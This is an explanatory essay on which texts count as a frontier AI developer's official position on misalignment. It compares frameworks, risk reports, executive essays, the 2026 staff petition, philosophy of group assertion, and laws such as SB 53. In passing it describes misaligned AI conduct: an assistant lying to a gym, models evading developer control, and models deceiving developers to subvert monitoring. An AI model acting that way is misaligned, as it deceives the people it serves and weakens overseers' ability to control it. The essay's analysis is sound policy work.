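# Which texts count as a frontier AI developer's official position on misalignment risk

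## What do frontier AI developers publish about misalignment, and who speaks in each text?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They write a good deal about the possibility that their own models will behave in ways nobody wanted. These discussions appear in policy documents, test reports, research papers, investor prospectuses, and essays on chief executives' own websites. The texts do not always agree, so anyone reporting a company's official position or comparing two companies first has to decide which texts count.

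Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developer did not intend. For example, a customer asks an AI assistant to cancel a gym membership. The gym lets customers out of their contracts only if they move abroad, so the assistant writes that the customer has moved to Portugal. The gym cancels the membership, but neither the customer nor the developer wanted the assistant to lie. If the customer had told the assistant to invent the move, this would be misuse, which means that a person uses the system for a bad purpose. Misalignment risk is the risk of serious harm from misaligned systems, as distinct from harm by people who misuse them. A false letter to a gym is hardly serious harm, but the same behavior might cause it in a system that helps to build its own successor. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system.

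Developers make these distinctions differently. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, misalignment covers any behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent", including the gym letter. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is much narrower and concerns systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely through sabotage. A company can therefore report, without contradiction, that its models misbehave every day and that misalignment risk is low.

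### The companies and the people

The five relevant companies are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, the Alphabet unit that makes Gemini; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Meta, the parent of Facebook; and xAI, which makes Grok. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

Dario Amodei is chief executive, co-founder and a director of Anthropic, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. After the sale, a company owned by Amodei and the six other co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta. Elon Musk founded xAI and runs SpaceX.

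The date of a remark matters for several of the other speakers because they have changed jobs, and the same person may have spoken as head of a company in July and in another role in September. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive on 5 August 2026 and became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, became the unit's chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

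### The kinds of text

In late 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, searched for each company's strategy for keeping AGI under control and found no explicit one at any of the five. Instead, they listed documents that differ in kind and in authority. For Anthropic, they listed a company statement from 2023, the scaling policy, an essay by Amodei and a post by a researcher, Sam Bowman. For Google DeepMind, they listed a safety framework and a long paper by the safety team, and for Meta, a framework and two blog posts by Zuckerberg.

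A strategy statement explains in general terms how a company thinks about the problem. OpenAI's has no named author, uses "we" throughout, and describes itself as a "current snapshot". A safety framework is more specific, tying levels of dangerous capability to safeguards the company says it will apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on such frameworks, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

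Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, including tests for misaligned behaviour. A risk report assesses the dangers of a company's current models together. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is built around eight numbered claims and includes a review of the argument written by Claude, one of the models under assessment. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the full report's length as 186 pages.

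Some companies also publish a document describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents seldom contain much about risk, but they set out what the developer intended, and misalignment is a departure from that intention.

Researchers also publish under their own names. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) posted *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on the company's alignment research blog, judging the risk from Anthropic's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". Leaders also write in the first person. Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with his early career as a biologist. Remarks to journalists are the least formal. Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape a staff petition on slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto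 war* (August 2026).

| Kind of text | Who signs | Known approval | Audience | How often revised | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy statement | Nobody by name; "we" | Not stated | General public | Irregularly | OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment*, 2025 |
| Safety framework | The company | At Anthropic, the board | Public, regulators, staff | Often; nine versions at Anthropic since 2023 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
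| Risk report or system card | The company | For Anthropic's risk reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Public, policymakers, outside experts | Risk reports every three to six months; system cards with new models | Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 14 August 2026 |
| Document of intended behaviour | The company | Not stated | Users, software developers, the staff who train models | Irregularly | OpenAI, *Model Spec*, first version May 2024 |
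| Technical paper by staff | Named researchers | Not stated | Researchers | Seldom | Google DeepMind's safety team, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, April 2025 |
| Research blog | Named researchers | Sometimes named internal reviewers | Researchers | Seldom | Bowman and colleagues, 28 October 2025 |
| Executive essay | The leader | Not stated | Policymakers, investors, public | Seldom; sequels follow | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026 |
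| Interview or social media post | The speaker | Usually nobody | News readers, followers | Hardly ever | Altman to reporters in Washington, in Axios, August 2026 |
| Testimony or submission to a government | The witness or the company | Not stated | Legislators, officials | Hardly ever | Altman before a US Senate subcommittee, 16 May 2023 |
| Securities filing | The company, its top officers and most directors | The signatories; the regulator does not vouch for accuracy | Investors | By amendment before the sale, then in regular reports | Anthropic, Form S-1, 26 October 2026 |

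Companies seldom publish who cleared a text, which is why so many entries under approval are blank. Anthropic is unusually open about how it approves two of its documents, the framework and the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the framework. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. For a risk report, in-house experts write the draft, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. The board and the trust normally see the report only afterwards, but they have to approve it when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway.

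A text's title is a poor guide to whose position it states. Bowman and colleagues called their text a risk report and put the company's name in the title, but four named people wrote it and described it as practice for obligations that might come later. Two colleagues and METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed it. The August 2026 report covers much of the same material but went through the formal procedure.

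Developers revise their safety frameworks often, so a quotation from one needs a version number. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute summarised Anthropic's policy as including a commitment to pause training or deployment if safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Five weeks later, it added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Depending on the version, a reader could quote "the policy" accurately and report a duty to pause, no general duty to pause, or an express freedom to do so.

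### Essays by leaders

For much of 2026, signed essays drew more attention than any other texts. Axios covered two weeks of them in July. On 14 July Hassabis, who was still chief executive, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release. On the 24th Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. On the 27th Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. On the 28th Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. The same day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published the petition that Altman later mentioned, which asked the US government to create tools for slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control.

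According to Axios' summary, only the petition was directly about loss of control. Huang and Zuckerberg were mostly worried about concentrated power, and Amodei's proposals also covered chip exports and Chinese competitors. A leader's essay on AI danger may contain little about misalignment, and a reader looking there for the company's view on it can easily mistake a passing remark for a considered position.

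AI chief executives were publishing essays like these before that July. Fast Company's *Your AI is emailing my AI—and nobody’s in charge* lists two earlier ones by Altman and two by Amodei. Zuckerberg published another essay on 10 August, arguing over 6,500 words that the most common concerns about AI are overblown, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported two explanations for why executives write these essays. Dan Wang of Columbia Business School thinks the companies have to explain why AI is useful before they can sell it. The communications specialist Patrick Riccards attributed the essays to vanity, saying technology chiefs "believe that their words are gospel". Under either explanation, the essays are partly advocacy aimed at regulators, investors and rivals.

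Personal essays also contain company news. In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures caught up. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the pause as the company's decision. One section of the essay also lists voluntary actions by Anthropic. The essay is on Amodei's personal site and opens with his life story, so a rule that excluded personal essays would also exclude a corporate decision.

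### Three meanings of "position"

A company's position on misalignment can be an assertion (what the company says is true), a commitment (what it says it will do), or a belief (what its leaders think). Suppose a safety framework includes the sentence "We will halt any training run in which a model tries to switch off its monitoring." That is good evidence of a commitment. It amounts to very little as an assertion, since the developer has not said that any model ever tried this or is likely to. It is even less informative about belief, because directors might adopt the rule out of alarm if they expected the event within a year, or because they thought the event almost impossible and expected the rule to have no effect.

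Real documents mix the three. Anthropic's framework contains commitments, but it also requires a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so a statement about the future can be a plan that the company allows itself to miss. The Risk Report consists largely of assertions, such as the claim that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour and has gone unnoticed.

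Securities filings are mainly assertions too. Their risk factors are passages that warn investors of things that could harm the company. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning contains no probability or commitment. The length of the risk factors is also a poor measure of a company's worry. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the 69,800 words of Anthropic's risk factors with 15,600 in Meta's, but Meta went public as Facebook in 2012, long before it trained frontier models. The content also depends on the audience. Anthropic (2026) put a short notice of the filing on its website the same day, which gave the stock symbol and the banks' addresses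 but did not mention AI risk.

Belief is the hardest of the three to find in an official document. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That is direct evidence of what one leader thinks, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything or separate misalignment from misuse. The S-1 comes closest to a corporate statement of belief. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that concern about catastrophic or existential risk exists "within our organization". The phrase doesn't specify how many people share the concern or whether the directors are among them.

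## What makes a statement the company's own?

Companies speak only through people, who also speak for themselves. Attribution means treating a statement by a person or team as the company's own. Philosophers have asked when this is justified for police departments, protest groups and tobacco firms, and most of the tests a reader can apply to an AI developer come from their answers.

### Three accounts of group speech

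In *Group Assertion* (2017), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that a group normally asserts something when a spokesperson intends to convey it, has authority to speak for the group on that subject, and speaks by virtue of that authority. Nobody in the group has to believe the claim. In Lackey's example, the tobacco company Philip Morris tells its spokesperson that, no matter what, its official view is that smoking is safe. When someone at a press conference asks about disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, the spokesperson answers that smoking does not cause it, and Philip Morris has thereby asserted this.

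A chief executive has authority to speak for the company on almost any subject, so on Lackey's account the status of an essay depends on whether the author wrote it as chief executive. A staff blog post usually fails on authority alone, because few researchers are authorized to state the company's view of its own risks. A researcher who writes that the company considers the risk low may well be right, but the sentence is one employee's report about the company.

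Kirk Ludwig, whose work Lackey discusses, treats a spokesperson as a proxy agent, someone whose act counts as another's. A person speaks for a group because the group and its audience accept the arrangement, much as a banknote has value because people accept it. Whether a chief executive's essay counts as the company's statement therefore depends partly on how staff, officials and journalists take it. A staff member's post would not become the company's just because readers mistook it for policy, since the company would not have accepted the arrangement.

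Lackey objects that a spokesperson can speak for a group without being accepted in that role. Suppose a police chief has the sole power to appoint a spokesperson and chooses a woman, Jane, in a town so sexist that nobody will listen to her. Jane still speaks for the department, even if the other officers resent her appointment. The objection matters here because many readers distrust what AI developers publish about safety. A safety framework is still the company's own statement even if critics dismiss it as marketing and are right about the motive.

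In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can be an agent in its own right if it can form beliefs and goals, keep them consistent and act on them. On this account, a chief executive's essay is evidence of a very influential input to the company's view, and a staff post is evidence of a minor one. Neither is the company's view unless the company's own process for forming views reaches the same conclusion.

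Philosophers still disagree about what counts as a group's assertion. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the standard division between assertions that members make jointly and assertions that a spokesperson makes for them. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's account cannot separate what a group states from what it implies, and proposes that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true. On this view, a company that pays for a large alignment team gives the impression that it takes misalignment seriously, but has not thereby asserted that the risk is high.

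### Why counting the leaders does not work

Finding out what most of a company's leaders think may not settle these questions, for reasons List and Pettit explain in their work on the discursive dilemma. Suppose three leaders, A, B and C, each consider two premises, that future systems could take over and that default training gives those systems dangerous aims. A leader who accepts both premises concludes that default training could end in a takeover, and a leader who rejects either premise rejects the conclusion.

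| | Future systems could take over | Default training gives them dangerous aims | Default training could end in a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 of 3) | Yes (2 of 3) | No (2 of 3) |

Each leader's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the company votes on the premises and then draws the conclusion, its official view is that default training could end in a takeover. If it votes only on the conclusion, its official view is the opposite, although nobody has changed their mind. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments for every combination of individual views. Even a reader with full and candid interviews of all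 three leaders would therefore need to know the company's procedure to determine its official view.

The dilemma disappears if one person decides the company's position, which may be roughly true at some companies. But then the reader needs evidence about who decides, and a count of opinions again doesn't provide it.

In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated a list of arguments by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that advanced AI would by default end in disaster. According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, they largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system towards a goal does not by itself give it that goal. They largely disagreed with Yudkowsky's complaint that there is no plan. The published tables sort the ratings for each argument from agreement to disagreement rather than by person, so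 readers can count how many members accepted each premise but cannot tell whether the same members accepted all of them. The team also noted that members often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk.

### The tests

An outsider seldom knows how a company forms its views, so they have to judge a statement from its text and context. A natural place to start is the speaker's authority, which covers only some subjects. For example, a spokesperson Philip Morris hired to discuss the safety of smoking cannot speak for the company about its favourite film. A developer's head of safety can probably speak for it about test results but probably cannot commit it to supporting a law.

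A person can come to speak for a group without being formally appointed. Lackey imagines protesters outside a dean's office, one of whom, Mary, tells reporters what the group thinks. On the first day, this is only her own account. If the protesters keep meeting and nobody objects, at some point Mary becomes their spokesperson. In much the same way, an executive can become a developer's spokesperson on misalignment if the developer lets them describe its view for years without correcting them.

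Someone with the authority to speak for a company does not always do so, even on duty. Lackey calls a spokesperson rogue if she strays outside her subject or pursues her own agenda, and her words are then hers alone. A bad spokesperson tries to represent the company but gets its view wrong through carelessness or poor reasoning, and her words still count as the company's. Since both might say the same sentence, an outsider often has to wait for the company's reaction to tell them apart. Companies tend to disavow a rogue, whereas they have to retract a bad spokesperson's mistake.

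Approval by a body inside the company is stronger evidence, because it is usually the closest an outsider gets to seeing the company decide. The clearest case is the board's approval of Anthropic's safety framework. Permission to publish shows that the company tolerates a statement, but not that it agrees. Google, for instance, has "internal publication restrictions", according to a commenter on *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A lack of approval is only weak evidence that a statement is not the company's own, since spokespeople often answer questions without consulting anyone.

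The choice between "I" and "we" is easy to check but also easy to misread. The notice on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* begins "We are Anthropic's Alignment Science team", so "we" should mean the team. But the summary of the pilot sabotage report on the same page refers to the risk from "our deployed models", and the company deploys models, not the team. Using "I" doesn't prove that someone is speaking privately either. A chief executive who writes "I have decided to delay the release" is reporting a company decision.

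A text on a company's own site has a better claim to be official than one on a personal page, if only because the company could take it down. But a company can publish a text under its name without adopting the text's claims. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter evidently from Google DeepMind argued that a separate research site mainly attaches the company's branding to the posts, which helps the company's reputation more than it helps readers. Publication channel and author seniority can also conflict. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, whose tagline is "Informal updates from the OpenAI team", lists a piece in which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Judged by channel alone, his piece would be no more official than a junior researcher's notes listed there.

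The research blogs rarely use disclaimers, which seem like the simplest test of whether a statement is the company's own. Anthropic's notice describes the contents as "research notes and early findings" that the team does not think warrant full publication. In *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's blog, staff compare the blog to "a lab notebook" and describe the posts as "written by researchers, for researchers". Both notices present the findings as provisional without addressing whether the company agrees with them. The DeepMind team was much more explicit in 2022: "these are our own opinions that do not represent the views of DeepMind". Such a disclaimer is good evidence of how the writers wanted the text to be read, but the company can still adopt the text later.

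A text whose official status was doubtful at first can become a company's own if the company later relies on it. Later reliance can also show which of two texts the staff consider authoritative, as happened with OpenAI's blog. The first post, as quoted by a LessWrong reader, opened by saying that OpenAI researches how to develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successors). The reader took this for OpenAI's stance and regretted that the safety team seemed to treat as settled a question it ought to be investigating. A staff member replied that if OpenAI could not do it safely, it should not do it at all, and quoted a paragraph the company had published earlier. The post now has the word "safely" in its first sentence and a footnote with that paragraph, in which OpenAI says it treats the risks of superintelligent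 systems as "potentially catastrophic". Another OpenAI researcher then went beyond the company's stated position, writing in the first person to give a personal view of which safety questions experiments can answer.

Reliance has limits too. A company that cites a paper for one result has not adopted the other forty pages.

Finally, a reader should check whether the company has withdrawn or replaced the text. Withdrawing a text changes the company's current position, but it doesn't erase what the company asserted before. Lackey makes this point against Deborah Tollefsen, another philosopher of group testimony, who requires that the group not object to what its spokesperson says. Under that requirement, Philip Morris could object years later and avoid responsibility by denying that it had ever vouched for the safety of smoking. The check is least useful when the company has neither withdrawn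 nor replaced the text. A strategy page from 2023 that is still online may be current policy, or the company may have forgotten about it.

### Can a chief executive speak privately?

Disclaimers are most contentious when the author runs the company. There is a good argument that a chief executive cannot set aside the role by calling an essay personal. Authority in Lackey's sense is a fact about who can speak for whom, and it doesn't lapse because its holder would prefer not to use it. The chief executive directs the staff, so anyone who wants to know what the company will do has reason to study what the chief executive believes. Editors and officials also read the essay because of the author's position. If the disclaimer worked, the author would still get that attention, but the company would avoid responsibility for the content.

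The reply relies on Lackey's condition that the speaker act by virtue of their authority to speak for the company. If Philip Morris's spokesperson, on holiday, tells his wife that the company disregarded valid evidence about the dangers of smoking, the company has asserted nothing, because he is speaking as a husband, even if he has the authority to disclose this on the company's behalf. Without this condition, a chief executive who disagreed with a board policy or guessed aloud about the future would commit the company to that view.

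People in office can speak off duty, but a public essay about the author's own industry is far from a clear example. How much a disclaimer achieves seems to depend on the content. A disclaimer should count for "I think there is a one in five chance that this ends badly," because any informed person might make that forecast. It has almost no effect on "We will postpone our next model," which the author can say only by virtue of the job. Many executive essays, including Dario Amodei's, contain both kinds of sentence, so a reader has to attribute them one at a time. Courts and regulators have their own tests for who made a statement.

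### The employees' letter of July 2026

Most of the tests apply to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the staff petition of 28 July. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing development, but they do not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

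The signatories' authority does not make the letter a statement by their four companies. Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, all signed it, and their job titles appear beside their names. But the heading describes the text as a statement from employees, the "we" who make the request are those employees, and the letter has its own website. The site also carries a notice that the personal comments below the letter "do not necessarily represent any company's views", though strictly this covers only the comments.

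By these tests, the letter belongs to the people who signed it, as a group. It is close to Lackey's second kind of group assertion, in which the members act together without a spokesperson, as when stranded tourists spell out a call for help in the sand.

The employees' open letter would be a statement by staff even if most of them had signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 are anonymous, so nobody can check what authority those signatories have. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) quotes a slightly later estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

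The petition bears on the official positions of two of the companies because they endorsed it. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI on the day of publication. The wording of each endorsement affects how much of the petition the company adopted. Anthropic's statement, as thezvi quotes it, begins, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff". It then cites Anthropic's research on recursive self-improvement from the month before as a reason, which makes a research publication part of the company's case. OpenAI said that at some future time, AI acceleration "may be so high that the world will need to pace" it. In the passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI does not repeat the petition's warning about systems that people cannot control. On Marsili's stricter view of assertion, OpenAI has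 committed itself to the possible need for pacing and to helping to build the tools, but the warning remains the signatories'. Anthropic went further by supporting the petition as a whole, although supporting a request need not mean endorsing every sentence that leads up to it.

Stan names only Anthropic and OpenAI as endorsers of the letter, so the signatures of Dragan and Zhao are evidence of what two senior people at Google and Meta think, not of either company's position. News coverage can blur this distinction. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many signatories, on what those people want, then paraphrases him as saying that "the companies" are looking for the option to slow down. Nothing in the letter supports saying this of Google or Meta.

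The signatories also had different reasons for signing, even within OpenAI. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao thinks that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, can imagine needing an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping. These four agree on a request for different reasons, much as Leaders B and C in the table above reject the same conclusion for different reasons. The letter's ambiguous wording made this possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that hack other companies now or machines that replace humanity later. Thezvi agrees that the phrase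 is ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice, because a more explicit letter would have had fewer signatures. As a result, neither the letter nor an endorsement of it reveals much about how likely its supporters think misalignment is.

### When there is no position

Sometimes nobody with authority has addressed a question, no company body has approved a text about it, and the company has not adopted anything its staff wrote. The company then has not asserted a position. Outsiders usually can't tell whether its leaders discussed the question and failed to agree, reached a view and kept it private, or never took it up.

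Silence of this kind does not settle what the group believes. Lackey points out that a person can authorise a lawyer to speak on her behalf but cannot authorise anyone to believe on her behalf. A company can therefore assert something that none of its members believes, as Philip Morris did about disease X, and its directors can all believe something that the company has never asserted. Failing to object to a speaker also differs from saying nothing about a subject. The protesters who let Mary talk to reporters acquired a public position because she supplied its content. If nobody had talked to the reporters, the group's silence would not have given it a position.

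Two commenters on LessWrong have argued over whether the developers have a position on why it is acceptable to build systems that might kill everyone. One could not recall any defence that engaged seriously with critics and that a leading company or its founders had officially endorsed. The other pointed to essays by chief executives, the companies' published safety plans and the DeepMind team's response to Yudkowsky. The critic answered that the DeepMind post expressly did not represent the leadership, and that the essays passed over the main objections. The defender thought endorsement was irrelevant, since an argument is equally good whoever makes it, and gave the example of a king who plans to vaccinate his people although a learned council advises against it. If other scholars answer the council and the king then says he agrees with them, he adds nothing to their case.

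When a company endorses an argument its employees have made, the argument gets no better, but it becomes the company's own, and others can hold the company to it. The DeepMind post is a substantial reply to a critic from people who work at the company, but the company itself has not adopted it.

Absence from a list is even weaker evidence. Thezvi remarked that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, was conspicuously missing from the July letter. That might reflect disagreement, fear of the management or the way the organisers circulated the text, and none of these would amount to a company view on loss of control. A careful comparison would record that xAI took no position on the letter, because listing it as an opponent would attribute to the company something that nobody there had said.

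## Which texts does the law hold a developer to?

Lawmakers have mostly started with the people a false statement could hurt, such as investors or the public, whereas philosophers' tests for attribution start with the speaker. Because lawmakers attach consequences to particular statements made to those people, a clearly official text can carry almost no liability, and a complaint against a company can include a remark the company would call personal.

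### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, together with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before. xAI therefore cannot avoid the threshold by reporting its revenue separately from SpaceX's.

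Under the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, such a company must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the use of models inside the company and the risk that a model gets around oversight there. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The state can penalise a company for departing from its own framework, which makes the framework close to a binding promise. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of such a departure with GPT-5.3-Codex.

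The company chooses which document the law holds it to. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The better-known scaling policy is still an official text, but not necessarily the one that California can enforce.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A misaligned system could do either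 of the last two. But a model that broke out of its developer's servers and did $10 million of damage would not meet the definition. Neither would a scandal that halved the developer's share price, because the act does not count lost equity value as damage.

The act bars any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule is limited to particular documents, so a developer could break either one in an interview as well as in a framework. But the rules apply to statements by the developer, and the act does not define when a chief executive's or a researcher's words count as the developer's. A court would have to decide that under the ordinary law on when employees speak for their employer.

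A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that tested a model carefully, reported a low risk and turned out to be wrong would be exempt. An executive who sincerely repeated that the risk was low without looking at alarming test results might meet the good-faith requirement but not the reasonableness one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments added the exemption and cut the maximum from $10 million.

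Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, worried that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since a company that says nothing cannot make a false statement. The worry is reasonable for voluntary texts, but it applies less to the framework and to the transparency report that must accompany each new model, where a large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Chief executives published long essays about the dangers of AI in the law's first year, so any chilling effect on leaders was weak. The effect may have been stronger on ordinary staff, but there is no way to count the posts they decided not to write.

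SB 53 also requires official statements that the public does not see. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months, and the act exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on the incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

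### The European code and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the act. The safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control, and gives misalignment as one of the possible causes of that loss.

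Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers loss of control. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta's refusal is an official position on the code but not on loss of control, and its duties under the act still apply.

A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office its full framework and, for each model, a report explaining why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. It publishes only summaries, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request. A developer may therefore make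 its most careful case that loss of control is an acceptable risk in a report that outsiders cannot read.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and until then a developer's statements create no liability under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's act. Like California's act, it will require large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

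### What investors can sue over

Securities law is older than any of these acts, and the sums at stake are much larger. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact that made it misleading. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence if the statement was false, but directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

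Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and section 11 caps damages at the price the public paid. That cap is about 81,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A court would almost certainly award far less, because actual damages depend on how far the shares fall because of the misstatement.

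Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it became effective. Anthropic first filed its registration statement, Form S-1, on 26 October with a notice that the preliminary prospectus "is not complete and may be changed", and then amended it. The regulator declared it effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). News reports from October, including those by Nolan and Mills, therefore describe a draft, which may differ from the final version that carries section 11 liability.

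The law also restricts what a company can publish around an offering, because regulators may treat promotional statements as an illegal offer of shares. When Anthropic announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft, it used a short notice under Rule 135, which permits little beyond the basic terms and timing. The absence of AI risk from such a notice is therefore not evidence that the company thought the subject unimportant.

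#### Opinions

Much of what developers write about misalignment is opinion, since nobody can measure the probability of losing control of a future system. The leading US case on opinions in securities filings is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over payments from drug makers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

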